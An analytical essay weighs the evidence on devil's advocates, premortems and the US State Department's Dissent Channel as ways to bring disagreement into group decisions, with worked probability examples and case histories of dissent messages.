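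Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) ran the experiment that best combines the two approaches. They studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course of action. Groups of three divided money between two options over several decisions. Some groups had agreed beforehand and others had not, and some of each kind had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed and used a devil's advocate. Having a devil's advocate may have given people who already had doubts an occasion to press them. However, persisting after a loss is sometimes sensible, so less escalation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

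### What "it doesn't work" could mean

Varol (2018) calls the devil's advocate "a misguided tool" and advises readers not to play the part. According to *conviction by proxy*, a newsletter post, staged devil's advocacy "doesn't work and may do harm". An assigned critic could be less effective than a real dissenter, no better than no critic at all, or harmful to the decision. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and only the first has much.

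Real dissenters did better than assigned critics on original thinking and on the number and quality of solutions in Nemeth's experiments, and on balanced information search in a 2002 study. None of these studies compared the two on a task with a right answer, since the pilot experiment had no devil's advocate. It is therefore uncertain how much of the advantage would carry over to the final decision.

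Having a devil's advocate is probably better than having no critic at all. Schwenk's meta-analysis found a benefit over expert advice without a critic, and groups with an advocate did much better on the murder mystery. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, though they suspect that the structure of the procedure may account for some of the improvement. Collins calls the research mixed and thinks devil's advocacy can help a group in some circumstances. Nemeth's experiment on the management problem can't show that an advocate is useless because, by her description, it compared devil's advocates with an authentic dissenter and included no group without a critic.

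The evidence that devil's advocates do harm is even weaker. It rests on Nemeth's finding that people who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts in defence of their first position than people who faced authentic dissent. To show harm, she would need to find that they also produced more of these thoughts than people in groups with no critic, and that their decisions were worse. Defending a plan can also be useful, because the planners may discover that they have no good defence for it.

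Harm is most plausible when leaders use the exercise as proof that they have heard the other side, as Ball's colleagues apparently did. That risk is a good reason not to let an assigned critic replace someone who disagrees, but it doesn't justify going without a critic when everyone in the room agrees.

### Getting real disagreement into the room

A leader can't order people to disagree sincerely. She can ask a known doubter to present the case against the plan, but Nemeth's results suggest that his colleagues may then see him as a devil's advocate. It would be safer to ask him what he thinks and make it clear that he is speaking for himself.

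Someone who really disagrees may prefer not to say so. Real disagreement makes meetings longer and can cause conflict, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that people may withdraw from the task or the group. The whole group benefits from an objection, but the person who raises it bears much of the burden, so groups will tend to hear fewer objections than they need. Klocke cites field research in which disagreement improved decisions only where members trusted one another. Officially assigning someone the role of critic may not protect them much either. Varol cites studies in which groups found assigned and authentic dissenters about equally likeable, which removes one of the main reasons to appoint a critic.

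An organisation can instead choose members who already disagree. Membership matters because a group's decision is often nearly settled before anyone speaks. In *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Ilaria Schlitz, Nemeth says that a jury's verdict matches the majority on its first ballot almost 90% of the time.

Choosing group members who disagree produces a livelier discussion, and the pilot experiment shows how much it could also raise the chance that one of them is right. When the researchers tried the materials on individual students, 11% preferred the best candidate, 25% preferred A, 33% preferred B and 31% preferred D. At those rates, about 30% of randomly formed groups of three would include someone who favoured the best candidate. If the organiser accepted only groups whose members all had different favourites, the figure would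 rise to about 53%. The organiser could do this without knowing which candidate was best.

This works for a hiring panel or a one-off review, where the organiser can ask people's opinions before choosing them. It is much harder for a board or an executive team, because the same members make many decisions, and people who disagree about one may agree about the next. A leader who picks the members can also use what they learn about people's opinions to keep dissenters out. Choosing people from different backgrounds does not replace choosing people with different opinions. Nemeth's example is the American cabinet, whose members differ in sex and race but are chosen for their loyalty and shared ideology.

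A group can also invite a known opponent from outside. The Catholic Church did this after it had abolished the traditional devil's advocate, when it asked the journalist Christopher Hitchens to argue against sainthood for Mother Teresa. Hitchens had already called her a fraud, so his opposition was clearly real. The Church heard him and decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that his criticism led to better scrutiny of the evidence, but this is a guess. Officials may also find it easier to dismiss an avowed enemy than a colleague.

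If the membership is fixed, a leader can still find out whether members disagree before they hear one another's views. Hesselberg (2024) recommends that members submit individual judgements before the meeting, anonymously if necessary, to a moderator who preferably has no power and no stake in the result. Everyone then presents arguments. Hesselberg contrasts this with a supreme court where the chairman speaks first and the others follow in order of seniority, so the junior judges can learn what their seniors want to hear before they speak.

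Hesselberg would also allow the moderator to share the judgements with the group. This is risky because, in experiments, groups did worse on hidden-profile tasks when members learned one another's preferences before exchanging facts. But a group can't benefit from disagreement that nobody expresses. A sensible compromise would be for the moderator to tell the group that its members disagree, collect the facts on every option, and only then reveal who prefers what. None of these experiments tested that exact sequence.

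A group could go further and replace discussion with a count of individual judgements. That would remove the pressure to conform, but it would have failed badly on the pilot task, where nearly everyone started with the wrong answer. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects to remedies that avoid shared thinking for a different reason. In *The Devil's Advocate's Advocate*, she argues that a group which punishes someone or declares someone a saint must be able to stand behind its reasons, and can do so only if it has deliberated. She defends the devil's advocate as a safeguard for that deliberation. Her argument doesn't address Nemeth's evidence about how people react to the role, but it explains why a group might want a critic in the discussion and not just a better way of adding up votes.

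When everyone still agrees after all this, there is no real dissenter to find. Klocke lists some measures that have improved decisions in earlier experiments, such as asking a face-to-face group to rank every option instead of choosing one. Nemeth recommends a practice at the investment firm Finchwood Capital. After its staff have chosen a stock, they spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong, then defend it under questioning. She tells Schlitz that this is "like a clone of authentic dissent". But the writers have just chosen the stock, so they don't believe the memo's conclusion when they start. If the memo works as well as Nemeth thinks, several days of serious work can make up for at least some of the missing conviction. In that case, the devil's advocates in her experiments may have failed partly because their audience only had to read a few typed objections.

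## Premortems: imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem gives a whole team much the same task as Finchwood's memo-writers, but takes only half an hour to half a day. Gary Klein, an American psychologist, developed it more than thirty years ago, and project managers, consultants and defence planners have since adopted it. Everyone, including the leader, criticises the plan at the same time, so the leader doesn't have to appoint a critic.

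### The procedure

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, gave the standard version:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes, each person independently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason that nobody has given yet. They keep going round until they have recorded them all.
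5. Afterwards, the project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

An earlier version, from a book Klein published in 2003, includes more follow-up. According to the National Weather Service's summary, *The Pre-Mortem*, the team deals with the two or three most worrying items straight away and holds another meeting about the rest. It then reviews the list every three or four months.

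Klein gives two reasons why a premortem should work better than asking what might go wrong. First, people who ask that question tend to keep assuming that the plan will work, which limits what they look for. If they take the failure as certain, they only have to explain it. Second, someone who raises a problem at the start of a project can seem disloyal to colleagues, but in a premortem everyone is told to find problems, so finding a good one shows skill. McKinsey's *Premortems* describes team members competing to raise the most worrying issue.

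McDermott (2023), who works at the research organisation MITRE, saw Klein show a class its agenda in 2022 and ask for questions or comments. Nobody had any. Klein then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, and hands shot up, because people had noticed several things that could have made the class harder to follow. Klein wants to break this kind of silence, but here he drew out the doubts just by asking about them, before anyone had imagined a failure. Leaders could try the same question before running a premortem, though it will probably work less well when the agenda belongs to the person who sets everyone's pay.

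One of Klein's examples looks a lot like a hidden profile. During a premortem on software for military air-campaign planners, a man who had said nothing through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have already written a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Different people had known about the problem and the solution, but neither had come up at the kickoff.

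Klein has the project manager read from their list first, and a technology company in McKinsey's article did the same, to show that honesty was safe. There is evidence that leaders do harm when they announce their preference early, but this is less of a concern here because everyone has written a list before the leader speaks. People can still leave their worst item unread, and a leader who opens with a trivial problem encourages them to.

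### Where the "30%" comes from

According to Klein, research in 1989 by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome if they imagine that it has already happened. Others have since repeated the figure, including EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, in *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017).

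Collins's *The premortem* describes an experiment in which Mitchell and her colleagues had some people imagine that an event had certainly happened and others consider that it might happen. Those who took the event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it, but the researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good.

Suppose a team lists ten reasons why a product launch could fail, four of which are real dangers, and a premortem increases the list to thirteen. If the extra reasons are as good as the original ones, the team now has about five real dangers on its list, and Klein's version of the claim is roughly right. But people may write down their best reasons first, in which case all three additions could be worthless and the list would still contain only four real dangers. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to compare the reasons with a failure whose causes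 they already knew, rather than just count them.

Mitchell and her colleagues were more careful than the people who cite them. They said only that looking back from an imagined future "might improve decision making", in a passage that FM magazine's *The premortem* quotes. Their result supports Klein's idea that certainty prompts more explanation, but it doesn't show that people predict failures better.

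### Do teams find real problems?

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff came closer to testing this in 2016. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, Collins reports, and trained each team in either premortems or brainstorming. The teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo that exploded only on contact a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems its planners had missed. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, proposed better changes to the plan, and caught more of the problems the planners had missed.

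This is probably the best evidence that premortems uncover real dangers. It covers only one scenario, though, and compares premortems with brainstorming, which is easy to outperform. A meta-analysis that Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott cite in *Premortem* found that people who brainstorm in groups come up with fewer distinct ideas than people who do it alone. In Klein's procedure everyone writes alone before anyone speaks, so writing alone, rather than imagining failure, could explain much of the advantage.

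A harder test is to compare the premortem with another exercise about failure. Researchers at Michigan Technological University asked 72 members of university organisations to evaluate their own group's plan for an engineering task, using either a premortem or a worst-case scenario. The number of reasons for failure and the number of solutions did not differ significantly between the two methods, although the kinds of reasons and solutions did differ. In a follow-up with 82 people and a more complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. Imagining failure as certain therefore doesn't reliably produce the extra explanations Klein expects when the alternative also makes people think hard about failure.

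The same university also tested teams that had to carry out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), small teams of army cadets completed six unfamiliar field challenges. They used a shortened premortem for half of the challenges and their usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem they made fewer errors and got stuck on one approach less often, and the course took no longer overall. (The 2016 presentation counts 48 cadets and a later account of the experiment counts 52.)

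Most premortem experiments measure only lists and ratings, so a result about performance is valuable. It was also sensible to compare each team with itself, because some teams are better than others. But about fifty cadets make up only a few teams, and they found out almost immediately whether a plan had worked, so it's hard to generalize the result to a company planning a two-year project.

EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems from projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. They took about three hours on average and produced 1,232 risks in total. Project teams later went through the work element by element to look for risks the premortems had missed. Of the 425 risks that ended up on the project registers, 313 (74%) had come from the premortems.

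That percentage overstates the premortem's advantage, because the premortem came first and its count included the obvious risks as well as the hidden ones. The later reviews still added 112 risks, with a similar mix of serious and minor ones. EFCOG concluded that premortems find risks far more efficiently than other techniques, but it had no comparison group and didn't report whether the projects turned out better. The records support using a premortem as a quick first pass before a more systematic review.

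### What happens to confidence

Klein also says that premortems reduce overconfidence, and he helped run the main experiment on this. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic. The students worked under five conditions, including a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons only. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either list did. The cons-only group was also looking for faults, so the premortem's larger effect suggests that assuming the plan has failed adds something to the search for faults.

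The students then suggested solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

Two later conference posters, apparently never published as full papers, also reported that premortems lower confidence. Keysor and colleagues gave 53 students a university's plan for handling a security breach, which required everyone to change their email password within five days. Some students imagined that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and some did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024). In a second experiment, 43 students did a premortem either alone or in a group, and confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The sample was small, but the result hints that the drop comes from imagining failure rather than from hearing other people's doubts.

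If so, these experiments provide little evidence for Klein's other mechanism, making criticism safe, which is the one a closed group needs most. Students in a laboratory risk little by criticising somebody else's plan. To test this mechanism, researchers would have to run premortems in teams where people have something to lose, and compare what members say with what they privately believe.

The other poster, *Problems with Premortems* by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports much bigger studies, three of them preregistered and one a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. The researchers compared people who imagined failing with people who imagined succeeding, imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. Premortems lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success.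 But people who did a premortem also blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. The researchers found no difference in whether people acted to improve their results.

The researchers call this blaming of outside causes a self-serving bias. For basketball it may be accurate, since a fan who picks the wrong winner had no control over the game. It is more worrying for a health goal, where someone who blames the weather has a reason not to change anything. The participants worked alone. In a team, a colleague might object if somebody blamed bad luck for a badly designed plan, but the whole team might also prefer to blame an outsider, such as a regulator.

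### What lower confidence is worth

McKinsey says that premortems reduce overconfidence more than other methods do, but the experiments measured confidence, not overconfidence. Nobody knows whether the flu plan would have worked, so we can't tell whether the students who lost the most confidence became more accurate.

Suppose a team gives its plan a 90% chance of success, when similar plans succeed 60% of the time. A premortem that lowers the estimate to 70% makes it more accurate. If the team had started at 60%, the same drop would leave it at 40%, and it might abandon a good plan. Planners are usually too optimistic, so in most cases a drop is probably an improvement. A leader can check whether a team is overconfident by looking at how often its past plans succeeded when it was 90% sure of them.

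A more accurate estimate is useless if it doesn't change what the team does. A team that will go ahead with any plan it gives more than a 50% chance of success will still go ahead if a premortem lowers its estimate from 90% to 70%.

Something like this seems to have happened in *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), a study of ten teams, with 68 members in all, that each spent a year developing a game. Early in the project, each team rated its plan, held a premortem and revised the plan. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to mitigate them. One of the main worries was that the games were too complex, with too many levels, for example, yet few teams scaled back their designs. All ten teams held a premortem, so the study can't show whether they would have been even more ambitious without one.

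The fixes in Klein's success stories required teams to give up much less. The air-campaign team could use an existing shortcut. In another project, a senior executive pointed out that the team wouldn't have time to prepare a business case before a corporate review, and the manager changed the schedule. Cutting levels from a game means giving up something the designers want. Premortems may therefore work well when the fix requires little sacrifice and badly when the team ought to build less, wait longer or stop. This is a guess from a handful of cases, but it would matter greatly to a company using a premortem before an AI release, where the fix may be to delay.

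In the flu experiment, the students' confidence recovered once they had thought of solutions, although nobody had tried them or checked that they would work. A team can likewise leave a premortem feeling that it has dealt with its problems when it has only written them down.

### Late premortems and lists that nobody owns

A premortem held after the team has committed itself is mostly for show. The Alliance for Decision Education warns that people facing a deadline are more likely to avoid hard truths and press on. EFCOG recommends holding the exercise once the team knows enough to criticise the plan, but before it takes steps it can't reverse. It adds that early in a project, naming a risk feels less like accusing a colleague. A late premortem can still improve the contingency plans, but people won't bother to mention a flaw that only a different plan could fix.

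Another weak point of Klein's 2007 procedure is that it ends by leaving the list with the project manager, who may have the most to lose from a delay. Giving each serious risk an owner, a deadline and a warning sign would be safer. The contractors at Savannah River go part of the way towards this. They write a response under each risk while everyone is still in the room, and can have each person mark the three risks that worry them most. The list then usually becomes the start of the project's formal risk register.

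McDermott ends her sessions by having everyone write down what they personally can do to reduce the chance of a fiasco. This gives people something to do, but it can miss risks that nobody in the room controls. If premortems push people towards outside causes, as Gandhi and colleagues found, there may be many such risks, and someone needs to report them to the people who do control them.

All these versions also end with the team improving its plan, and none makes the team ask whether to drop it. Leaders could correct this by writing down beforehand which findings would make them abandon the plan.

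In government, the list of problems a premortem produces can cause trouble. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, describe using the technique on American defence strategies. They worried that internal opponents would use the results against the strategy, that somebody would leak them to the press or Congress, and that participants would water the strategy down until it carried little risk and little benefit. So they held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. They say the exercise always taught them something new in a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts, which is encouraging, though learning something new is a fairly low standard for success.

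People probably speak more freely without a record, but then nobody can ask the leader six months later what happened to a particular warning. A trusted group is also likely to share the blind spots of whoever wrote the plan. EFCOG suggests adding a "wild card", an experienced person with no direct connection to the project. Including an outsider makes a leak slightly more likely, but an insular team probably needs one more than it needs secrecy.

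## The State Department Dissent Channel

A premortem draws only on the people who take part in it, but the first person to notice that a foreign policy is failing may be a junior diplomat abroad. That diplomat's reports normally reach Washington only if an ambassador approves them. Since the early 1970s, the US State Department's Dissent Channel has let diplomats bypass their superiors and send their objections to Washington directly. Diplomats have used it long enough to give some idea of what a protected route for disagreement can achieve.

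### Origins in the Vietnam years

Dean Rusk, the secretary of state who had argued against George Ball in 1965, took the first step in 1967 when he formalised the Open Forum, a volunteer association of younger officers who were supposed to bring new views into policy debates (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). In 1970 the department began a management reform that produced more than 500 recommendations, including one that officers be free to submit a dissenting statement.

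The same year, about 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter against the invasion of Cambodia, and somebody leaked it. President Nixon phoned a senior official, U. Alexis Johnson, in the middle of the night and demanded that he fire them all. Johnson put him off, according to Bird's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (1984), an investigation based on dozens of interviews.

In February 1971 the department gave its officers the right to dissent without penalty, but it didn't tell them where to send a dissent or what would happen to it. The first instructions followed in November. Within weeks the New York Times suggested that the real purpose was to stop leaks.

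The department may well have wanted both fresh ideas and fewer leaks, and at first one channel can serve both aims. Once messages arrive, a secretary who wants fresh ideas has to act on the good ones, but preventing leaks only requires keeping dissenters hopeful enough not to call a reporter.

### What the rules promise

The fullest public version of the rules is *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual. It opened the channel to US citizens employed by the department or by three related agencies, including the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid. Contractors, retired staff and foreign nationals can't use it. This shuts out a lot of local knowledge. Going by the staff numbers in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), about two-thirds of the department's workforce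 are local hires at posts abroad, most of them citizens of the host country.

A message has to concern foreign policy, and the author is supposed to have no other way of getting the view across in full and on time. It then goes through these steps:

1. The author writes a telegram or memo under the heading "Dissent Channel", giving his or her name and post. Nobody has to approve the contents, and an ambassador who receives the message must send it on promptly even if he disagrees with it.
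2. The Policy Planning Staff, the secretary's own strategy office, immediately copies the message to the secretary of state and to three other senior officials: the executive secretary, the deputy secretary and the under secretary for political affairs. The Open Forum's chair gets a copy too.
3. The director of Policy Planning acknowledges the message within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, or six to twelve weeks. The chair of the Open Forum has to clear the reply.

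The department promises authors confidentiality but not anonymity. Anyone who punishes an author, or reveals the message or its author to unauthorised people, can face discipline up to dismissal and, in rare cases, criminal penalties. Supervisors may not mention a dissent unfavourably in a performance evaluation or mark an author down for the opinions in it. An author who suffers reprisals can report them to the department's inspector general and file a grievance over a bad evaluation.

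These rules give authors a right to an answer, which Ball never had. But the office that writes the answer works for the secretary whose policy is in dispute. The author can't appeal, and nobody has to look at the policy again. The rules also can't make the secretary read the messages. In 1984 a group within the Open Forum complained that neither the secretary nor the under secretary ever saw them.

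### How many messages there have been

The messages are classified, and the published totals look inconsistent. The Foreign Service Journal gave one of the lower long-run totals in 2011 and a much higher one in a 2023 history written by department insiders.

| Count | Period | Total | Messages in 1977, the record year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1971 to November 1984 | 123 | 28 |
| Congressional Research Service | 1971 to 1995 | More than 200 | Not given |
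| The Foreign Service Journal, 2011 | First three decades | More than 250 | 30 |
| The Foreign Service Journal, 2023 | Retired files | 404 | 33 |

Most of the gap comes from the counts covering different periods. The 2023 history also gives an average of almost nine messages a year from 1972 to 2017 (404 messages over 46 years, or 8.8 a year). If about 250 of those were sent in the first three decades, the remaining 150 or so averaged nearly ten a year. The figures for 1977 suggest that the earlier counts also missed some messages. If the 2011 total was too low by the same proportion as its figure for 1977, the later rate was closer to eight a year.

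Bird counted five messages in 1983 and three by November 1984, and concluded that the channel was dying. But the 2011 count put the first 200 messages between 1971 and 1991, which implies that use recovered after Bird wrote, to an average of about 11 messages a year. About 50 of those 200 concerned general topics such as housing allowances, so the totals overstate the number of objections to foreign policy.

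The record number of messages in 1977 may also owe less to the Carter administration's openness to dissent than people usually assume. Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, sent as many as a dozen of them, possibly more than a third of the total. He did so partly because his embassy refused to forward his ordinary reports.

Even at nine messages a year, few people use the channel. The department had about 25,000 American employees in 2017, so it received roughly one message a year for every 2,800 of them.

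### Six messages and what became of them

The table shows separately whether each of six well-known messages got a serious answer, led to any change, and turned out to be right. Claims that the channel "works" often confuse these outcomes, but a message can get a serious answer and change nothing, or turn out to be right after everybody has ignored it.

| Message | Answer | Leak | Was it right? | Did policy change? |
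|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, April 1971 | White House pressed for the consul's removal | Spread widely within the government | Yes, in predicting a new country | No |
| Bosnia, 1992 | No published reply | Yes | Events in 1995 gave it some support | Yes, three years later, mainly for other reasons |
| Syria, June 2016 | Secretary met some of the authors | Yes | Unknown, since nobody tried the plan | No |
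| Travel ban, January 2017 | White House told objectors to comply or leave | Yes, in draft | Partly a question of values | Yes, after court rulings |
| Afghanistan, July 2021 | Secretary read it and replied | Yes, after Kabul fell | Yes on the collapse, too optimistic on the date | Little, if at all |
| USAID, March 2025 | No published reply | Yes | Some early evidence in its favour | No |

The East Pakistan message, often called the first Dissent Channel message, was sent before the channel had any instructions. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, let his staff use the consulate's telegraph to protest against Washington's silence while the Pakistani army killed civilians. The Foreign Service Journal says seven people wrote the telegram, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it carries 20 names and that it predicted the emergence of a new nation. Bangladesh won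 its independence that December. The dissenters were right about where the war was heading, but Nixon was friendly with Pakistan's president and needed Pakistan for his opening to China, so he kept his policy and had Blood moved back to Washington.

The usual example of success is a leaked 1992 message that criticised the weak American response to the war in Bosnia. Some people credit it as an impetus for the Dayton Accords, and the Congressional Research Service lists it as the one public case that appeared to affect policy. The timing makes this hard to believe, because American policy changed little until the summer of 1995. In the five months before the parties reached the accords that November, Bosnian Serb forces massacred about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, a Croatian offensive drove Serb forces back, and NATO bombed Serb positions for about three weeks. The message may instead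 have helped keep the argument for intervention alive among officials.

In 2016, 51 diplomats used the channel to call for military strikes on the Syrian government to force it to negotiate. John Kerry, the secretary of state, met some of them within days, so they got a better hearing than most dissenters. President Obama still didn't order the strikes. President Trump later bombed Syria twice over its use of chemical weapons, but those brief attacks weren't the campaign the diplomats wanted, so they don't show whether it would have worked.

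The biggest protest was against Trump's travel ban, which barred entry to citizens of seven mostly Muslim countries. Nearly 1,000 employees reportedly signed a dissent message, and a draft reached the press while people were still adding their names. Sean Spicer, the White House press secretary, said that the signers should "either get with the program or they can go". Trump replaced the order with a narrower one about five weeks later, but federal judges had blocked the first version by then, and their rulings are enough to explain the change.

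A message with 1,000 signatures is almost impossible to keep secret, so it is closer to a petition than to the confidential warning the rules were written for. The secretary can see from the signatures how strongly his staff feel, but more signatures don't give him more facts about the policy.

The Afghanistan message was much closer to the original idea, because the people who wrote it had first-hand information. On 13 July 2021, 23 people at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Taliban were advancing quickly and that the city could fall soon after American troops left on 31 August. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he had read the message and replied to it. On 14 July the White House announced flights for Afghans who had worked for the United States. The timing doesn't show that the message worked, because President Biden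 had promised in June to get these people out, and officials were already planning the operation when the message arrived.

Kabul fell on 15 August, 23 working days after the dissenters sent their warning. Under the rules, a reply after 30 working days would still have counted as prompt. Blinken later pointed out, correctly, that the message hadn't predicted a collapse before the troops left. This is a weak defence, because the dissenters were asking him to move faster and the situation was worse than they had feared.

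The USAID message came too late to stop the decision it opposed. By March 2025 the administration had already frozen most foreign aid and cancelled thousands of grants and contracts. Hundreds of staff signed the protest, but the agency stopped running aid programmes that July. The American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, later gave an award to ten of the officers behind the message, named in *The Foreign Service Journal* (2026). The message had warned of an opening for rival powers. After the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States pledged about $9 million and China more than $137 million, according to the association's *At the Breaking Point* (2025). That fits the warning, but China might have pledged as much without the aid cuts.

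These six are a poor sample of the channel's messages. Messages usually become famous because they challenge a president on something he cares about, and such challenges are the least likely to succeed. Bird's interviews covered more than 20 ordinary messages, including some small successes. An officer in Panama suggested signs to warn American travellers about a dangerous stretch of the Pan-American Highway, and the signs went up. An officer in Geneva objected to a rule that American delegations must vote against all new spending by UN bodies. The rule would have made them oppose a study of human rights in Soviet-occupied Afghanistan, even though the administration would probably have welcomed the study. After two rounds of argument among senior officials, the ambassador to the UN gained the power to make exceptions.

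In a third case, junior officers at the UN mission argued against voting to seat the delegation of the Khmer Rouge, the movement responsible for the Cambodian genocide. They briefly persuaded Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, but the department's Asia specialists convinced him to return to his original position. A senior official had helped the officers redraft their message although he disagreed with it, and in the Geneva case an assistant secretary took the author's side. A dissenter probably needs a senior official like these, who can press the argument in meetings the dissenter can't attend.

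The Foreign Service Journal's insiders see much more influence. They report that messages have prompted reviews, shifted timetables and affected how leaders thought about the same problem years later. The first two claims are plausible for ordinary messages, and the insiders have seen files that outsiders can't. The last is almost impossible to test, because within a few years leaders will nearly always have other reasons to reconsider. Accurate messages don't always get attention, either. One officer in Poland warned that the government was about to impose martial law, which it then did, and the officer never got a reply.

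### Fear, from the 1970s to the 1980s

Many officers told Bird that they were afraid to use the channel, with reason. In 1974 Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus desk, filed a dissent against Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost his job within days. Five months later he received a reply that only acknowledged receipt of his message. His career recovered after Kissinger left, and he became an ambassador.

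Purcell fared worse after his embassy disputed his report that communists did not control Australia's trade unions. He used the Dissent Channel and then received the lowest performance rating of his career. A second ambassador asked Washington to transfer him. Purcell took early retirement and pursued a grievance. In 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that he had used the channel properly and that his superiors had penalised him for it, and removed the bad ratings from his file. He also wanted those responsible reprimanded, but the board replied that neither ambassador had a personnel file to put a reprimand in, because neither was a career officer.

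Purcell won almost everything the rules allowed, but only after he had left the service, and the embassy's leaders faced no penalty. An officer deciding whether to write a dissent message would notice that.

Senior officials gave Bird a more positive explanation for the small number of messages. Alfred Atherton, who headed the Foreign Service, thought the decline might show that the system was working, because people could get their views across in other ways. Some officers agreed that they did not need the channel. One said he had sent a blocked telegram to his ambassador as a memo, knowing that the ambassador would like it and order it sent.

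### What silence tells the secretary

Atherton's explanation and the officers' fear would both produce fewer messages, but they should lead a secretary to opposite conclusions.

Suppose the secretary oversees 100 policies and 30 of them are failing. A failing policy has a 60% chance of prompting a message, and a sound one has a 20% chance because almost any policy draws some objection. She will get messages about 18 failing policies and 14 sound ones. When a message arrives, the chance that the policy is failing rises from 30% to 18 in 32, or 56%. Of the 68 policies that nobody writes about, 12 are failing, so silence lowers the chance from 30% to 18%.

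Now suppose that fear stops three out of four messages, so that a failing policy has a 15% chance of drawing one and a sound policy has a 5% chance. On average she hears about 4.5 failing policies and 3.5 sound ones. A policy that draws a message is still 56% likely to be failing (4.5 out of 8), as before. But 25.5 of the 92 policies that nobody writes about are also failing. A policy that draws no message is therefore 28% likely to be failing, barely below the 30% for all 100 policies.

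The danger is that she will think her staff are still speaking freely and expect about 16 failures among the 92 quiet policies when there are really 25 or 26. Reading every message carefully won't help, because there is nothing wrong with the ones she gets.

Fear may also change who writes. If only people with overwhelming evidence still dare to, a message becomes stronger evidence that the policy is failing. But if careful officers stop writing while habitual objectors continue, a message could become worthless as evidence. For example, if the chance of a message were 15% whether the policy was failing or sound, receiving one would leave her estimate of the chance of failure at 30%.

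She can't tell from the number of messages whether staff are afraid or content. She could check whether ordinary reports still contain bad news and disagreement, as they should if Atherton was right, or ask staff anonymously whether they are holding anything back.

### Fear and the rules since 2025

Dissent was already uncomfortable before 2025. In The Foreign Service Journal (2015), a new officer in Mexico described how senior colleagues visibly tensed when she questioned immigration law or the manual. The department has since begun rating employees on "fidelity", which the American Foreign Service Association describes as fidelity to the administration. In the association's 2025 survey of more than 2,100 diplomats, 77% called this a major or moderate concern. Of those reconsidering their careers, 41% mentioned fear of being personally targeted.

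The fidelity rating could weaken the channel's protection without any change to the channel's written rules. A supervisor still may not write that an officer sent an irritating dissent, but he could give her a low mark for fidelity, and she would have to prove that the dissent was the reason.

The American Foreign Service Association repeated its survey in August and September 2026. In the association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), some respondents said that reports from abroad had to match Washington's political views and that unwelcome news was going unreported. Others worried that the department might use AI to capture their emails. CBS News reported in *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says* (2026) that 74% of respondents ranked political interference among the three most urgent problems in the Foreign Service.

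A department spokeswoman dismissed the 2026 findings as the work of "disgruntled employees who apparently have a lot of time on their hands". The department was friendlier in 2025, when it told Axios that Secretary Marco Rubio "values candid insights" (*Dangerously low*, 2025) and a senior official told Hansler that career diplomats were integral to making policy (*Trump administration changes have left US diplomats demoralized*, 2025). CBS News also reports that the department says it has adopted dozens of changes proposed by employees, but these were about streamlining bureaus, which is a safer subject to raise than the president's foreign policy.

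The department has a point about the sample. The survey was voluntary, only 1,061 of 6,400 members answered, and the association is a union in open conflict with the department. Unhappy people were probably more likely to reply. But the 74% who were concerned about political interference come to about 780 people, so at least 12% of everyone asked shared the concern. Frightened people may also have avoided the survey, even though it was anonymous. Neither survey's main results cover use of the Dissent Channel. They show a climate in which people would probably hesitate to write, but they don't measure how many did.

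In October 2026, The Steady State, a group of former security officials, asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate news reports that officials had asked candidates for promotion how they voted (*The Steady State Asks State Department Office of Inspector General to Investigate*, 2026). The department denies the reports.

The channel still exists on paper. The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), in force since September, exempts "the Department's internal dissent channel" from the review that public statements need. The diplomats' association has counted 43 substantive changes in the personnel volume of the Foreign Affairs Manual alone. The changes it highlighted for members in The Foreign Service Journal's *FAM Changes* (2026) include none to the Dissent Channel.

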